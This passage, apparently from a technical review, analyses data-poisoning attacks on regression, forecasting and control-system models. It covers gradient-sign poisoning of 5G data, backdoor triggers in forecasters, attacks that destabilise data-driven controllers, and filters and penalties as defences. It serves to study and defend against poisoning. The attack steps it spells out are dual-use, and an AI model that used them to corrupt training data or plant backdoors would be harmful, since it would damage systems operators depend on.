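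The recovery is also less impressive than it looks. If the regression model was never retrained, the poisoning did not damage it, and any filter that leaves mostly clean test records will restore the original score. If it was retrained on the filtered records, a linear model with eleven features needs only a few hundred clean records to approach its best accuracy. The slight improvement over the original MSE of 38.51 is probably due to chance, since the MSE on 5,029 records would typically vary by about 0.8 between samples.

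### Language models as detectors

A companion paper, *Investigating cybersecurity incidents using large language models in latest-generation wireless networks* (2025), tested whether language models could recognise the same kind of attack. It compared six models, each fine-tuned on records from the simulated network, and the best reached an F1 of 0.89. The study used 41,837 records and another 500. Their total is 40% of the 105,842 users, the same size as the sample set aside for poisoning.

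The paper gives the attacked fraction as 0.99. If the test set had the same proportion of poisoned records, an F1 of 0.89 would be poor, because labeling every record as poisoned would score 0.995. On a balanced test set, that approach would score only 0.67, so 0.89 would be good. LightGBM did better in the main study, although the two tests may not have used the same proportion.

An altered record printed in the companion paper suggests what the detectors may have detected. Its received power and line-of-sight flag both appear as −0.00, which is how a program can show a small negative number rounded to two decimal places. But received power can't be negative, and the flag can only be −1, 0 or 1. In the original data, path loss tends to be lower when power is higher or the line of sight is clear, so an attacker who wants to raise the predicted path loss would probably lower both features.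 Subtracting 10⁻¹⁰ from a flag of 0 gives a value that rounds to −0.00.

If the language models received records rounded in this way, the minus sign may have been the only visible trace of the attack. The tree-based classifiers could have used the same minus sign in the unrounded numbers. This inference rests on one printed record, but it is easy to check. If it is right, a rule that rejects negative power and invalid flags would catch many of the altered records without machine learning, and an attacker who left the flag alone and kept the power positive might evade all of these detectors.

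### Similar experiments

No independent team appears to have replicated the 5G experiment. The companion paper cites an earlier article by Legashev and Zhigalov in *Cybersecurity Issues* about attacks on regression models in 5G networks, but that article comes from the same group. A benchmark for tabular data by He and colleagues included the gradient-sign step, but it tested attacks on already trained classifiers without retraining them.

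The most relevant measurements come from a defence that Krishan and colleagues tested on their household electricity data. They added copies of training records perturbed by the gradient-sign method, kept the correct labels, and trained a new model on the larger set. The new model's RMSE on clean test data was 0.0761, compared with 0.0764 for the original model. With copies made by the iterative method, it was 0.0802. So training on a mixture of clean and perturbed records did almost no harm, as the calculations for the error-maximising step would suggest.

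They repeated the experiment on data from hard disks, where the model predicts how many days remain before a disk fails. The RMSE on clean data fell from 0.0715 to 0.0206 with gradient-sign copies and to 0.0129 with iterative ones. Some of this improvement may come from the larger training set. The original model's results were also unstable, with an RMSE of 0.85 on the validation data, about twelve times its RMSE on the test data. The electricity result is steadier, but its test set covers only about 140 days.

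Madabhushi also includes gradient-sign records in training as a defence. The models it protects predict power consumption so that operators can spot anomalies. Without this defence, manipulated inputs can make such a model predict an unrealistic consumption of more than 100 kilowatts, and the attack may then go unnoticed. Neither study tests the directed step on nearly all the records, where the calculations predict the most damage.

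Other poisoning attacks do more damage with far fewer poisoned records. Müller and colleagues report that adding 2% poison raised the MSE to 150% of its original value, a larger increase than Legashev and colleagues obtained by altering nearly all the data. Jagielski and colleagues never used more than 20% poison. Both attacks could give records badly wrong labels, whereas the 5G attack did not change the labels. But a limit of 10⁻¹⁰ on each change seems artificial when the attacker can alter 99.999% of the data set.

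### What a decisive experiment would report

A rerun of the 5G study should first make the procedure unambiguous. Carnerero-Cano and colleagues publish their own attack as an algorithm that specifies which training records the attacker replaces and when the model is retrained. This much detail would resolve most of the doubts about the study.

The main result should be a table of four cases, combining clean or altered training records with clean or altered test records. The table should give the average error as well as the MSE and R² for each case. The experiment should measure ε in standard deviations of each feature and include several fractions between 95% and 100%, where the calculation above predicts the sudden increase.

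It also needs a comparison with changes that don't use the gradient. *Gradient-Based Defensive Poisoning Against System Identification Attacks on Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026) compares its perturbations with two kinds of random signal of the same average size, and bases its results on 30 independent training runs. Sievers (2026) also uses random perturbations as a baseline for attacks on energy forecasts.

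For the 5G data, adding a constant to every record's power value would be a better comparison than random noise. Under the same assumptions as before, moving each power value up or down at random by ten standard deviations would raise the MSE after retraining by only about 0.3%, so the gradient-sign attack would look extremely effective by comparison. If adding a constant also raises the MSE by 33%, the damage comes from the constant shift, and the attacker didn't need a gradient.

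The rerun should test the detectors on attacks that were not in their training data and that produce only valid values, and compare the results with those of a simple range check. To measure recovery, it should filter the poisoned training set, retrain the regression model on what remains, and test that model on the full clean test set of about 21,200 records.

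## How does gradient-based poisoning affect forecasts and models of control systems?

In a table such as the 5G records, an attacker can alter one row without changing the others. Forecasting models and models of machines usually learn instead from signals, which are measurements of the same quantity at regular intervals. A program turns a signal into training records by sliding a window along it. The readings inside the window are the features, and the reading or readings that follow are the label. Neighbouring windows overlap, so changing one reading alters many records, including the label in some of them.

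### One reading in many records

Suppose a signal starts with the readings 10, 12, 11, 14 and 12, and a model predicts each reading as 0.6 times the previous one plus 0.4 times the one before that. The third reading, 11, is the target of one prediction and an input to the next two. The table shows how the squared error of each prediction would change if that reading rose slightly.

| Role of the third reading | Error of the prediction | Gradient |
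|---|---|---|
| Label for the first two readings | +0.2 | −0.40 |
| Latest input when predicting the fourth reading | −2.6 | −3.12 |
| Earlier input when predicting the fifth reading | +0.8 | +0.64 |
| **Sum** | | **−2.88** |

An attacker would lower the 11 if they considered only the prediction of the fourth reading, and raise it if they considered only the fifth. The archive holds just one third reading, so the attacker has to add up the gradients and, in this case, lower it. An evader would leave out the first row because evasion doesn't change the true value that the forecast tries to match, but editing the archive unavoidably changes this label.

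The same reading can appear in many of a forecasting model's input windows, but many attacks on forecasts compute a separate change for every window. *Temporally Unified Adversarial Perturbations for Time Series Forecasting* (Su, Bao and Zhang, 2026) points out that nobody could carry out such an attack on a real signal, because it assigns several contradictory values to the same moment. In the paper's experiments, the models read 96 past values, so a single reading can appear in 96 windows. The paper's own attack adds up the gradients for each moment across these windows.

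They tested the idea as an evasion attack on four neural networks, changing each reading by at most 10%. On hourly data from electricity transformers, summing the gradients raised the average MSE by 10.9%. A similar method that treated each window separately, then kept one of the conflicting changes at random, raised it by 6.4%. Attacks that ignore the overlap may therefore look stronger in experiments than they would be against a real data feed.

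### Jagged changes do more harm than smooth ones

If a gradient-sign step of size ε raises one reading and lowers the next, the gap between them changes by 2ε, which can be easy to see in a plot. *Smooth perturbations for time series adversarial attacks* (2022), a study of classifiers, reports that image attacks applied to time series leave sawtooth patterns and spikes.

Smoothing the perturbation makes it harder to spot but can also make it less harmful. Take a long series with a variance of 1, in which each value is 0.9 times the previous one plus random noise. Least squares learns the weight from the covariance of neighbouring values divided by the variance. If an attacker adds a perturbation with a variance of 0.04 that is unrelated to the series, the weight becomes

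weight = (0.9 + c) / (1 + 0.04)

where c is the covariance between neighbouring perturbations. It appears in the formula because every reading serves both as an input and as a label. The table compares three perturbations of the same strength.

| Perturbation added to every reading | Typical jump between neighbours | Learned weight | Rise in clean MSE |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.45 | 0.900 | – |
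| Slow drift, as smooth as the series itself | 0.46 | 0.900 | 0% |
| Independent random noise | 0.53 | 0.865 | 0.6% |
| Zigzag of +0.2, −0.2, +0.2 and so on | 0.60 | 0.827 | 2.8% |

The zigzag does more than four times as much damage as noise, but it also increases the jumps the most. Its effect grows if the operator forecasts further ahead by applying the model repeatedly. After ten steps, the clean model's forecast retains 35% of today's deviation from the average, while the forecast from the model poisoned with the zigzag retains only 15%. An attacker who bases the perturbation on the data, as gradient-based attacks do, could do more harm than any of these perturbations.

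A change to one recorded value can also look unnatural if later values don't reflect it. *Analysis and Detectability of Offline Data Poisoning Attacks on Linear Dynamical Systems* (Russo, 2022) studies systems whose next state depends on the current state, a control input and random disturbances. Suppose each state is 0.7 times the previous one, plus half the input and some noise. If the attacker raises one recorded state by 1, that state rises by 1 relative to the value expected from the state and input before it, and the next state falls by 0.7 relative to its own expected value. A real disturbance would cause only the first deviation, because its effect would carry over into later states and gradually fade. To imitate one, the attacker would also have to raise the following states by 0.7, 0.49 and so on. Russo concludes that keeping the changes small is not enough to hide them.

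Conversely, data can pass a check of each signal on its own and still be useless. In Russo's example, the attacker replaces the recorded inputs with new random numbers from the same distribution. The new inputs are unrelated to the recorded states, so the estimated effect of the input shrinks from 0.5 towards zero. Testing the relationship between the inputs and states exposes the attack. With 1,000 samples, the F-statistic, a standard measure of how much a variable explains, was about 233 on clean data and 0.15 on the poisoned data.

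### Teaching an intruder the wrong motor

Poisoning can also serve as a defence. An intruder who wants to sabotage a machine unnoticed first needs a model of how it behaves. System identification is the process of learning such a model from recorded inputs and outputs. In *Gradient-Based Defensive Poisoning Against System Identification Attacks on Cyber-Physical Systems*, Fernandes and colleagues try to spoil the intruder's model by poisoning the signals the intruder intercepts. They intend the method for decoy systems, since false readings in a real plant could disturb the plant.

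Their test case is a simulated electric motor that switches at random between standstill and a speed of 1 radian per second. The intruder records the controller's output and the motor's speed 50 times a second, and trains a neural network to predict the current speed from the current controller output and a few earlier speeds. The defender doesn't know the intruder's network, and computes the poison as follows:

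1. Train 30 surrogate networks on the clean recordings. They differ only in their random starting weights.
2. For each surrogate, compute the gradient of the squared prediction error with respect to each recorded speed, and add up the gradients from every input window that contains it.
3. Average these sums over the 30 surrogates, so that the result doesn't depend on the quirks of one network.
4. Divide by the largest average in absolute value and multiply by ε.
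5. Keep only the largest changes, either 25%, 50% or all of them, and set the rest to zero.

Step 4 changes only the most sensitive reading by the full ε and the others in proportion to their gradients, whereas a gradient-sign step changes them all by the full ε. Fernandes and colleagues also poison only the transients, the two seconds after each switch, because data from a motor running at constant speed contain little information about its dynamics. The sum in step 2 covers each speed where it is used as an input but not where it is used as a label, although the intruder will train on the altered value in both roles.

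The method doesn't account for retraining when it computes the poison, but Fernandes and colleagues tested the poison by training new networks on it. For each of twelve combinations of ε and sparsity, they trained 30 networks on the poisoned recordings and tested them on the clean ones. The experiment is one of the few direct tests of whether gradients from already trained models can poison a new regression model.

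For comparison, they also poisoned the recordings with either Gaussian noise or a pseudo-random binary sequence, which switches irregularly between two values. Both random signals had the same root mean square (RMS) size as the gradient-based poison. They measured damage by the largest absolute error during a two-second simulation. The table gives the median ratio, across the twelve combinations, of the error under gradient-based poison to the error under the random signal.

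| Intruder's method | Compared with Gaussian noise | Compared with the binary sequence |
|---|---|---|
| Neural networks | 2.14 | 2.42 |
| N4SID | 9.08 | 8.52 |

N4SID is a standard algorithm that fits a linear model of the system. The defender computed the poison on neural networks, so the second row shows that the poison transfers to a very different method. The poison still worked when the defender altered only a quarter of the readings in each transient.

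The ratios for N4SID are larger because random signals hardly affected it, but its absolute errors were generally lower than those of the networks. The simulated motor is a linear system of the order that N4SID assumed, so the algorithm had little freedom to fit noise. The gradient-based poison has almost opposite shapes when the motor starts and when it stops, and it distorts every transition consistently. Fernandes and colleagues suggest that a linear method may fit this distortion as if it were a property of the motor.

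That explanation leaves it unclear how much the gradient contributes. The random noise presumably differed from one transition to the next, while the designed poison repeated. A fairer comparison would draw one random shape and repeat it, with the sign reversed, whenever the motor starts or stops. If that did as much damage as the designed poison, repetition would explain the designed poison's advantage. The clean networks also had a mean MSE of only 0.000016, or a typical error of about 0.004 radians per second. The tested values of ε, from 0.05 to 0.20, are 12 to 50 times that error, so it isn't surprising that poison of this size did some harm.

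Fernandes and colleagues left out eight neural networks whose MSE exceeded 1, in most cases because their predictions became unstable. Three had been poisoned with Gaussian noise and five with the binary sequence, so leaving them out makes these random signals look less harmful than they were. But the two groups contained 720 networks, and the eight could have affected at most three of the twelve comparisons for Gaussian noise and five of the twelve for the binary sequence. The gradient-based poison did more damage in every comparison among the remaining networks, so including the eight could lower the medians but not push them below 1.

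The study has other limits, most of which Fernandes and colleagues acknowledge. The surrogates and the intruder's networks share an architecture and training procedure. The study measures stealth only by the RMS size of the poison and the number of altered readings. An intruder who lined up the transients and averaged them would cancel random noise but reinforce the repeated poison.

The signals also contain a mismatch of the kind Russo describes. The controller computes its output from the motor's speed by a fixed formula, and the defender alters only the recorded speed. With the controller in this study, a sudden change of 0.1 in the speed should immediately move the output by about 0.017, but the recorded output doesn't respond. An intruder who worked out the formula could look for such gaps. Nobody has yet tested whether an intruder with the spoiled model would be caught.

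### An evasion method under another name

Fernandes and colleagues say they adapted their method from earlier work on poisoning, *Small perturbations are enough* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2022). However, that work appears to concern evasion. Its abstract describes altered time series that fool the forecasting network LSTNet and several other models, and it doesn't mention retraining.

Su and colleagues describe the two algorithms from that paper in more detail. The first takes a gradient-sign step on the absolute error instead of the squared error. The second masks each time step in turn to measure its effect on the forecast, then keeps the perturbation only at the most important steps. Both compute changes to the input of a trained model. The second probably inspired the sparsity setting in the motor study.

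The small perturbations in the title of Wu and colleagues' paper are therefore evidence of how sensitive trained forecasters are, not of how much false data it takes to spoil their training. The motor study includes the retraining that their study lacks, but for a much simpler system than the industrial series they used.

### From a wrong model to an unstable controller

A controller designed from a wrong model can cause physical damage. Digge, Vanelli and colleagues (2026), in *Data Poisoning Attacks Can Systematically Destabilize Data-Driven Control Synthesis*, prove that an attacker can guarantee that the controller destabilizes a linear system, without knowing the system or the design method. The attack exploits the structure of a signal and uses no gradients.

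Consider a system whose next state is 0.9 times the current state plus the control input. In the recorded data, the attacker adds twice the current state to each next state, so the system appears to multiply its state by 2.9. A controller that sets the input to K times the state appears to stabilise the system if 2.9 + K lies between −1 and 1. For every such K, 0.9 + K lies between −3 and −1, so the real system's state changes sign and grows at each step. The same argument applies to any system of this type if the attacker adds or subtracts at least twice the state.

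An attacker can easily change the data if they consist of separate pairs of states before and after a step. In a continuous recording, the state after one step is also the state before the next, so changing it affects both steps. Digge and colleagues solve this by building the false recording step by step, carrying each change forward to the next state.

They argue that this consistency makes the attack hard to detect. That seems optimistic for systems that are stable to begin with. A stable system multiplies its state by a number between −1 and 1, and adding or subtracting 2 always produces a number outside that range. The false recording then describes a system whose state grows without bound even with no input. In the example, the least conspicuous choice is to subtract 2, which gives a factor of −1.1. A state of 1 would then change sign at every step and exceed 100 after 50 steps. An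 operator who knows that the plant normally settles down would be unlikely to accept such a recording.

### False reports from mobile base stations

The motor study covers one small simulated system. *Poisoning Attacks on Deep Learning based Wireless Traffic Prediction* (Zheng and Li, 2022), an older study, used real measurements and an attack that accounts for retraining. It tested neural networks that forecast mobile traffic from recent values and from values at the same time in earlier periods. Many base stations, called clients, send their records to a central server, which trains one model on all of them.

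Zheng and Li took records of text messages, calls and internet use from 100 areas in Milan and 100 in Trentino, and kept the last seven days for testing. In each group, 20 of the 100 clients were malicious. A malicious client knew only its own data and did not cooperate with the others, but it could alter the features and labels of all its training records. The limit ε was 20% of the difference between the highest and lowest traffic in its records, so labels could be wrong by up to that amount. This gave malicious clients much more freedom than the 5G attack allowed.

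The client looks for changes that would make the trained model worse on its own clean records. Solving this exactly would require computing the hypergradient through all of training, so the attack instead trains a surrogate network for one step on the altered data and computes the gradient of the error on clean data with respect to the changes. It averages these gradients over two surrogates, adjusts the changes, and repeats.

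The server's model also learns from 80 honest clients, so surrogates trained only on an attacking client's altered records would be a poor match for it. Zheng and Li therefore mask the changes at random. In each round, every altered record has a 20% chance of keeping its change, and otherwise the surrogate trains on the clean version. The surrogate thus learns from about the same mixture of clean and altered data as the server's model. In their comparison, the masked attack did more damage than both the unmasked attack and uniform random noise.

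The table shows results for an LSTM, a neural network for sequences. The last column gives the error when the server first applied a filter that Zheng and Li designed for this kind of data.

| Data | MSE without attack | MSE after poisoning | Increase | MSE after poisoning and filtering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Milan, text messages | 0.317 | 0.580 | 83% | 0.339 |
| Milan, calls | 0.065 | 0.162 | 149% | 0.090 |
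| Milan, internet | 0.108 | 0.368 | 240% | 0.137 |
| Trentino, text messages | 2.008 | 3.596 | 79% | 2.432 |
| Trentino, calls | 0.672 | 1.140 | 70% | 1.537 |
| Trentino, internet | 3.845 | 6.402 | 66% | 3.107 |

The attack didn't depend on knowing the server's network. When the clients used a different type of network as their surrogate, the error was slightly higher on Milan text messages, at 0.613, but lower on internet traffic, at 0.279. In further tests on the Milan data, the error rose steadily as Zheng and Li increased ε, and it also rose with the number of malicious clients.

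The filter relies on poisoned records being more jagged than real traffic, which seldom changes much from one moment to the next. It adds up the absolute differences between neighbouring values in each record and removes the records with the largest totals. On the Milan data, this kept the error low at every ε that Zheng and Li tried, and a larger ε may make the poisoned records easier to find. A more general filter, which removes records far from the average, produced a higher error than using no filter in five of the six cases, because many clean records also lie far from the average.

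On Trentino calls, the filter on neighbouring values raised the error from 1.140 to 1.537, more than twice the error without an attack, probably because real call traffic there has sharp peaks that the filter removed along with the poison. On Trentino internet traffic, filtering brought the error below its original level, which Zheng and Li attribute to outliers in the original data. The operator must also choose how many records to remove. In these tests, the share of records removed equalled the share of malicious clients, which a real operator wouldn't know.

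Zheng and Li tested the filter only against attackers who did not account for it. An attacker who did could add a penalty for large jumps and produce smoother poison. The calculation with the zigzag and the slow drift suggests that smoother poison would do less damage, at least in a simple linear model, but these experiments don't measure how much less.

A more basic problem is that Zheng and Li's algorithm changes each record separately, even where records overlap, so the same hour of traffic can have different values in different records. This works only if clients send the server ready-made records. If they send the original series and the server cuts it into windows, malicious clients would have to choose one value for each hour. The results of Su and colleagues suggest that this would weaken the attack unless the clients added up the gradients. A server that does receive ready-made records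 could compare overlapping ones and reject any client whose values disagree.

### Backdoors in forecasting models

Some attackers want a forecaster that works normally until they activate it. *BACKTIME* (Lin, Liu and colleagues, 2024) inserts a short trigger into the training series, followed by the pattern the attacker wants the model to forecast. The attack altered 3% of the time steps in 30% of the variables of a road traffic data set. When the trigger appeared, the average gap between the forecasts and the attacker's pattern was 17.5, compared with 35.6 for clean models, while the error on clean inputs rose only from 17.3 to 18.2. *Beyond Immediate Activation* (2026) describes a version in which the pattern appears later in the forecast, at a point the attacker chooses. *BadTime* (Xiang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) extends the forecasts under attack from 12 steps to 720 and changes the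 clean error by less than 1% on average, but its attacker also controls the training process. Defences from image classification adapt poorly to these attacks. In *TIMEGUARD*, Nguyen, Liang and colleagues (2026) tested thirteen of them. Those that look for unusual training losses failed, because with numerical labels and overlapping windows the losses on poisoned and clean records soon become similar. Their method selects trustworthy data for each variable separately instead of accepting or rejecting whole windows. On the road traffic data, it widened the gap between the triggered forecasts and the attacker's pattern from 14.2 to 39.3, and raised the clean error by about 3%.

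## Which settings decide how much damage is done?

In the experiments described so far, poisoning raised the model's MSE by anywhere from almost nothing to a factor of more than 150. Much of this range comes from the settings researchers chose for the attack and the model. Even ε, which papers usually give as a single number, is hard to interpret without knowing how the data were scaled.

### The same ε in different units

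For example, a linear model might predict path loss in decibels from two features. Distance has a weight of 0.05 per metre and a standard deviation of 100 metres. Received power has a weight of −2 × 10⁹ per watt and a standard deviation of 10⁻⁹ watts. The table shows how far a gradient-sign step on each feature moves the prediction under two limits.

| Limit on each change | Shift from distance (decibels) | Shift from power (decibels) |
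|---|---|---|
| 10⁻¹⁰ in the original units | 0.000000000005 | 0.2 |
| 1% of each feature's standard deviation | 0.05 | 0.02 |

Under the first limit, power can change by a tenth of its standard deviation and distance by only a trillionth of its own, so the attack works only by changing power. Under the second limit, distance matters more than power. If the operator had recorded power in nanowatts, the weight on power would be −2, and an ε of 10⁻¹⁰ would not noticeably change either feature.

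Rescaling the data only partly solves this problem, because some researchers divide each column by its standard deviation, while others map its lowest value to 0 and its highest to 1. With the second method, a single extreme value can alter how large a change ε allows. Suppose incomes run from 0 to 200,000, with a standard deviation of 40,000. An ε of 0.01 then allows a change of 2,000, or 0.05 standard deviations. If one person with an income of 10 million is added, the same ε allows each income to change by 100,000, or 2.5 times the old standard deviation.

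### Values that a table can't contain

The gradient-sign step assumes that every feature can move by a small amount in either direction. A yes-or-no flag can only switch completely, which moves a linear model's prediction by the flag's full weight. In a column of whole numbers, such as the number of rooms in a house, any change smaller than one half disappears in rounding. Categories are harder still. To change someone's type of employment, an attacker has to turn off the flag for the old type and turn on the flag for the new one. These flags can make up most of a table's columns. In the warfarin data, 67 features became 167 columns after Jagielski and colleagues converted the categories into flags.

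Some columns also depend on others. The 5G records, for example, contain both a user's coordinates and the distance to the antenna. Suppose a user is 60 metres east and 80 metres north of the antenna, and so 100 metres away. A linear model gives each coordinate a weight of −0.02 per metre and distance a weight of 0.05 per metre. To raise the prediction with an ε of 1 metre, the directed step lowers both coordinates by 1 metre and raises the distance by 1 metre, which adds 0.09 to the prediction. But the new coordinates are 98.6 metres from the antenna and the altered distance is 101 metres, so anyone who recalculated the distance would notice the mismatch.

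An attacker who wants to keep the columns consistent has to count the effect of each coordinate on the distance. One metre further east adds about 0.6 metres of distance, and one metre further north adds about 0.8, so the slopes become

east: −0.02 + 0.6 · 0.05 = +0.01

north: −0.02 + 0.8 · 0.05 = +0.02

Both signs have reversed, so the attacker now has to raise the coordinates instead of lowering them. The prediction rises by only 0.03, which means the constraint removes two thirds of the attack's effect on this record.

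### Success and visibility in TabAttackBench

A benchmark by He and colleagues measures how well attacks on tabular data work and how visible they are. It covers only evasion of trained classifiers, so its success rates don't carry over to poisoning. Its measurements of visibility are more relevant, since a poisoner also wants altered records to look normal.

They scaled every numerical column to between 0 and 1 and tried limits (ε) from 0.01 to 1 on logistic regression and three kinds of neural network. The success of the gradient-sign attacks most often levelled off at an ε of 0.3. For values spread evenly between 0 and 1, that is about one standard deviation, or ten times the step that Gupta and colleagues used on flight records. But the level varied widely. It was 0.07 for every model on a particle-physics dataset and 1 for some models on other data.

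He and colleagues measured visibility by counting how many altered records were outliers, given how the columns normally vary together. On census data, nearly all the records altered by the gradient-sign methods (FGSM, BIM and PGD) were outliers, compared with 20% to 46% of those altered by DeepFool, which looks for the smallest change that alters the predicted class. The researchers conclude that the gradient-sign methods are effective but easy to notice, and that DeepFool is the best compromise between being effective and being hard to notice. A regression model has no class boundary at which DeepFool could stop, so an attacker would have to choose how large an error is enough.

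The outlier test uses the Mahalanobis distance, whose square is δᵀΣ⁻¹δ from the section on what a model learns. Moving two strongly correlated columns in opposite directions makes this distance large, so the poison is stronger but also easier to detect.

Some of the differences between attacks in the benchmark probably come from ε. He and colleagues say they compared the visibility of all three gradient-sign methods at a standard ε of 0.3. At that setting, no record in a breast cancer data set with 30 features could move further than 0.3 · √30, or 1.64, but they report an average distance of 2.11 for PGD against one of the networks. The distance for BIM was 0.34. Their appendix lists separately tuned values of ε for that network, 1 for PGD and 0.1 for BIM. They attribute the sixfold gap in distance to the way PGD optimises, but the tenfold difference in ε is a simpler explanation.

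The benchmark is also only weak evidence that extra steps add little. FGSM, BIM and PGD had almost identical success rates on several data sets, but the step size is unclear. He and colleagues first describe each step as a tenth of ε and later give BIM's default as 0.2. If they used 0.2, BIM would reach any limit below that in its first step, much as FGSM does. The large steps also made BIM less effective at high limits. Against one network, its success rate on another physics data set fell from 100% to about 40% as ε grew. The drop disappeared with steps of 0.05 and 20 iterations instead of 10.

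Flags caused a different problem, because an altered flag can take a value such as 0.2, which a real table would not contain. PGD altered about half of the flags whatever the model, while FGSM and BIM left nearly all of them unchanged when attacking neural networks. He et al. attribute the difference to the way PGD projects records back into the permitted range. PGD's random start may be enough to explain it, because it moves every column regardless of the gradient, and clipping then cancels the moves that would take a flag below 0 or above 1.

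### Number of poisoned records, labels and surrogates

Most attacks on regression try to maximise the MSE, as Carnerero-Cano and colleagues point out, so the published figures are for attackers who would not do any less damage to avoid detection.

For such an attacker, the share of poisoned records matters a great deal. The earlier example with copies of one record suggests that the extra error in a linear model should grow roughly with the square of p when p is small. But Müller and colleagues found roughly linear growth for most models as p rose from 0 to 10%, possibly because their attack, Flip, starts with the records whose labels it can change the most, so each additional record does less harm than the one before. Jagielski and colleagues' results for LASSO on loan data are also close to linear, with an MSE of 0.030 at 12% poison, 0.034 at 16% and 0.038 at 20%.

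Controlling the labels probably matters even more, although no experiment described here isolates this effect. With twenty equally useful features and an ε of 0.1, a gradient-sign step can create a mismatch between features and label of at most 0.45. The single added record at (3, −3) in the section on retraining had a mismatch of 6. Jagielski and colleagues compared attacks that adjust a label with attacks that leave it fixed, but every attack started from a false label. Their comparison therefore measures the benefit of refining a false label, which was sometimes zero. For LASSO on the loan data at 20% poison, adjusting only the features gave an MSE of 0.033, and adjusting the label too gave 0.032. The best attack on ridge regression for the same data kept the initial false labels.

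The effect of a poorly matched surrogate is also uncertain. In tests by Jagielski and colleagues, the optimised attack usually did more damage when computed on substitute data, although an attacker should not benefit from knowing less. The attack may have got stuck at a poor local solution, and different data may have led it to a different one. StatP varied much less, with an MSE on substitute data between 0.89 and 1.11 times the original. Each result is an average of only five runs, and the surrogate always used the same learning algorithm as the victim.

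### When ridge regression helps

The penalty in ridge regression makes it harder for poison to create large weights. The protection is greatest for columns that vary little. In an earlier example, the attacker changed an irrelevant column with a standard deviation of 0.1, and the retrained model gave it a weight of about 2. With a ridge penalty, that weight becomes

covariance of the column with the residuals / (variance of the column + λ/n)

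where n is the number of records. The altered column has a variance of only 0.02, so even a small penalty reduces its weight considerably. The useful feature has a variance of 1 and barely shrinks.

| Penalty λ/n | Rise in clean MSE without an attack | Rise in clean MSE with the attack |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 16% |
| 0.02 | 0.2% | 4.1% |
| 0.05 | 0.9% | 2.2% |
| 0.1 | 3.3% | 3.7% |
| 1 | 100% | 100% |

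The best penalty under attack is close to 0.05, but without an attack any penalty does harm. The protection also depends on scaling. Analysts often divide every column by its standard deviation before fitting a ridge regression. Here that would make the penalty equally strong for both columns, and a penalty of 0.05 would still let the attack raise the MSE by 15%.

Ridge regression can even increase the damage an attack does. The record at (3, −3) flattens the fitted line, and the penalty flattens it further. That record raises the MSE on the 100 clean records by 12% without a penalty and by 17% with a λ of 5 (a λ/n of about 0.05).

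Granziol derived a related result for kernel ridge regression, which can fit curves. If an attacker adds m nearly identical records with the same false label, the prediction at a nearby point shifts in proportion to

m / (nλ + km)

Here λ is already a penalty per record, and k is the kernel's measure of a poisoned record's similarity to itself, often 1. With k = 1 and nλ = 10, ten copies achieve half of the largest possible shift. If nλ is 100, ten copies achieve only 9%, and the attacker needs a hundred to reach half. The largest possible shift doesn't depend on λ, so a stronger penalty increases the number of copies the attacker needs but doesn't reduce the maximum damage. The formula assumes that the poisoned records dominate the prediction at that point. Granziol also proves that a penalty on the model's sensitivity to its inputs always makes it fit the training data less closely. In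 a linear model, this penalty amounts to a larger λ.

### Why a fixed penalty misstates the risk

Many studies fix the strength of the regularization penalty before attacking the model, but a real operator may readjust it when the data change. Carnerero-Cano, Muñoz-González and colleagues (2021) compared the two approaches for logistic regression in *Regularization Can Help Mitigate Poisoning Attacks... with the Right Hyperparameters*. They let the defender tune the strength using a small set of trusted records while the attacker, who could also see those records, optimised the poison.

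*Hyperparameter Learning under Data Poisoning* (Carnerero-Cano, Muñoz-González and colleagues, 2023) extended their earlier work to neural networks and a second type of penalty. Each of its three tasks was to tell two kinds of image apart, such as a handwritten 0 and an 8. The models learned from 5,000 images, of which the attacker replaced up to 1,750, or 35%. The defender had 500 trusted images for two tasks and 1,000 for the third. All results are averages over ten random splits of the data.

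For logistic regression, the test error rose sharply under attack if the model had no penalty or one chosen by cross-validation on clean data. A very strong fixed penalty kept the error stable under attack but made the model less accurate when there was no attack. When the penalty's strength was learned from the trusted images, the error without an attack was about as low as with no penalty, and the error under attack rose only moderately. The learned strength increased with the amount of poison and then levelled off. The penalty helped neural networks even more, probably because a flexible model gives the attacker more ways to change what it learns.

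A fixed penalty strength can therefore mislead. A weak penalty exaggerates the danger to an operator who has trusted data and keeps adjusting the model, while a very strong one makes the model look safe but hides how poor its predictions are. More trusted data didn't always help in these tests. For two of the three tasks, logistic regression with a learned penalty had a lower error when the trusted set was smaller, perhaps because the attacker used the same set to improve the poison.

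These models were all classifiers, and the defender's advantage depended on trusted records. The closest evidence for regression comes from Müller and colleagues, who chose each model's settings by cross-validation on the poisoned data, as an operator without trusted records would have to. On the warfarin data, 2% poison still raised ridge regression's mean absolute error from 8.49 to 10.99. Cross-validation on poisoned data scores a model partly on how well it predicts the false labels, so it may not select a stronger penalty when one is needed.

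### Decision trees and tabular foundation models

An attacker cannot directly use gradients to poison a decision tree, because the tree's training loss has no gradient. *Timber! Poisoning Decision Trees* (2024) presents what it describes as the first white-box poisoning attack designed for trees, and extends it to random forests, which average many trees. That work covers classification, and Müller and colleagues did not include trees among their seven regression models. The effect of gradient-sign poison on tree-based regression is therefore largely unmeasured.

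A calculation suggests that using a tree does not automatically protect against poisoning. The earlier tree for the four phone users has a prediction that jumps by 2 bels at 200 metres. If the attacker adds 10 metres to every training distance, the retrained tree splits at 210 metres. Its predictions for clean users between 200 and 210 metres are then 2 bels lower than the original tree's, and its other predictions don't change. If users are spread evenly from 100 to 300 metres, the average prediction falls by 0.1 bels, the same as when this attack is used on the straight line. If the users' true losses lie on the original line, the MSE also rises by the same amount for both models, 0.01. The difference is that the attack on the tree affects only 5% of users, while the attack on the line affects all of them.

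Tabular foundation models are networks that have already learned from many tables. They make predictions for a new table by reading its labelled rows as context, without adjusting their weights. An attacker with access to such a model can therefore compute the gradient of a prediction with respect to a context row directly, without accounting for retraining. *Targeted In-Context Poisoning of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) tested classification on one such model, TabPFN, and measured how much different context rows contributed to its answer. Without an attack, rows with the correct label supplied 93% of the vote on average. When two poisoned rows changed the answer, they supplied 55% of the vote, and rows with the correct label supplied only 10%. The attack targets chosen predictions, so these results don't show how much two rows would raise the error on a whole test set.

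### The settings compared

The next table brings together the calculations and experiments for each setting. The predictions are for linear models.

| Setting | Predicted effect | Measured effect | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perturbation size ε | With one feature, doubling ε from 0.1 to 0.2 standard deviations makes error-maximising poison about five times as harmful | Zheng and Li's traffic forecasts got steadily worse as ε grew | Moderate: real data, but the attack also changed labels |
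| Poisoning fraction p | Extra error grows with the square of p when p is small | Müller and colleagues found roughly linear growth up to 10% | Strong for false labels, weak for gradient-sign steps |
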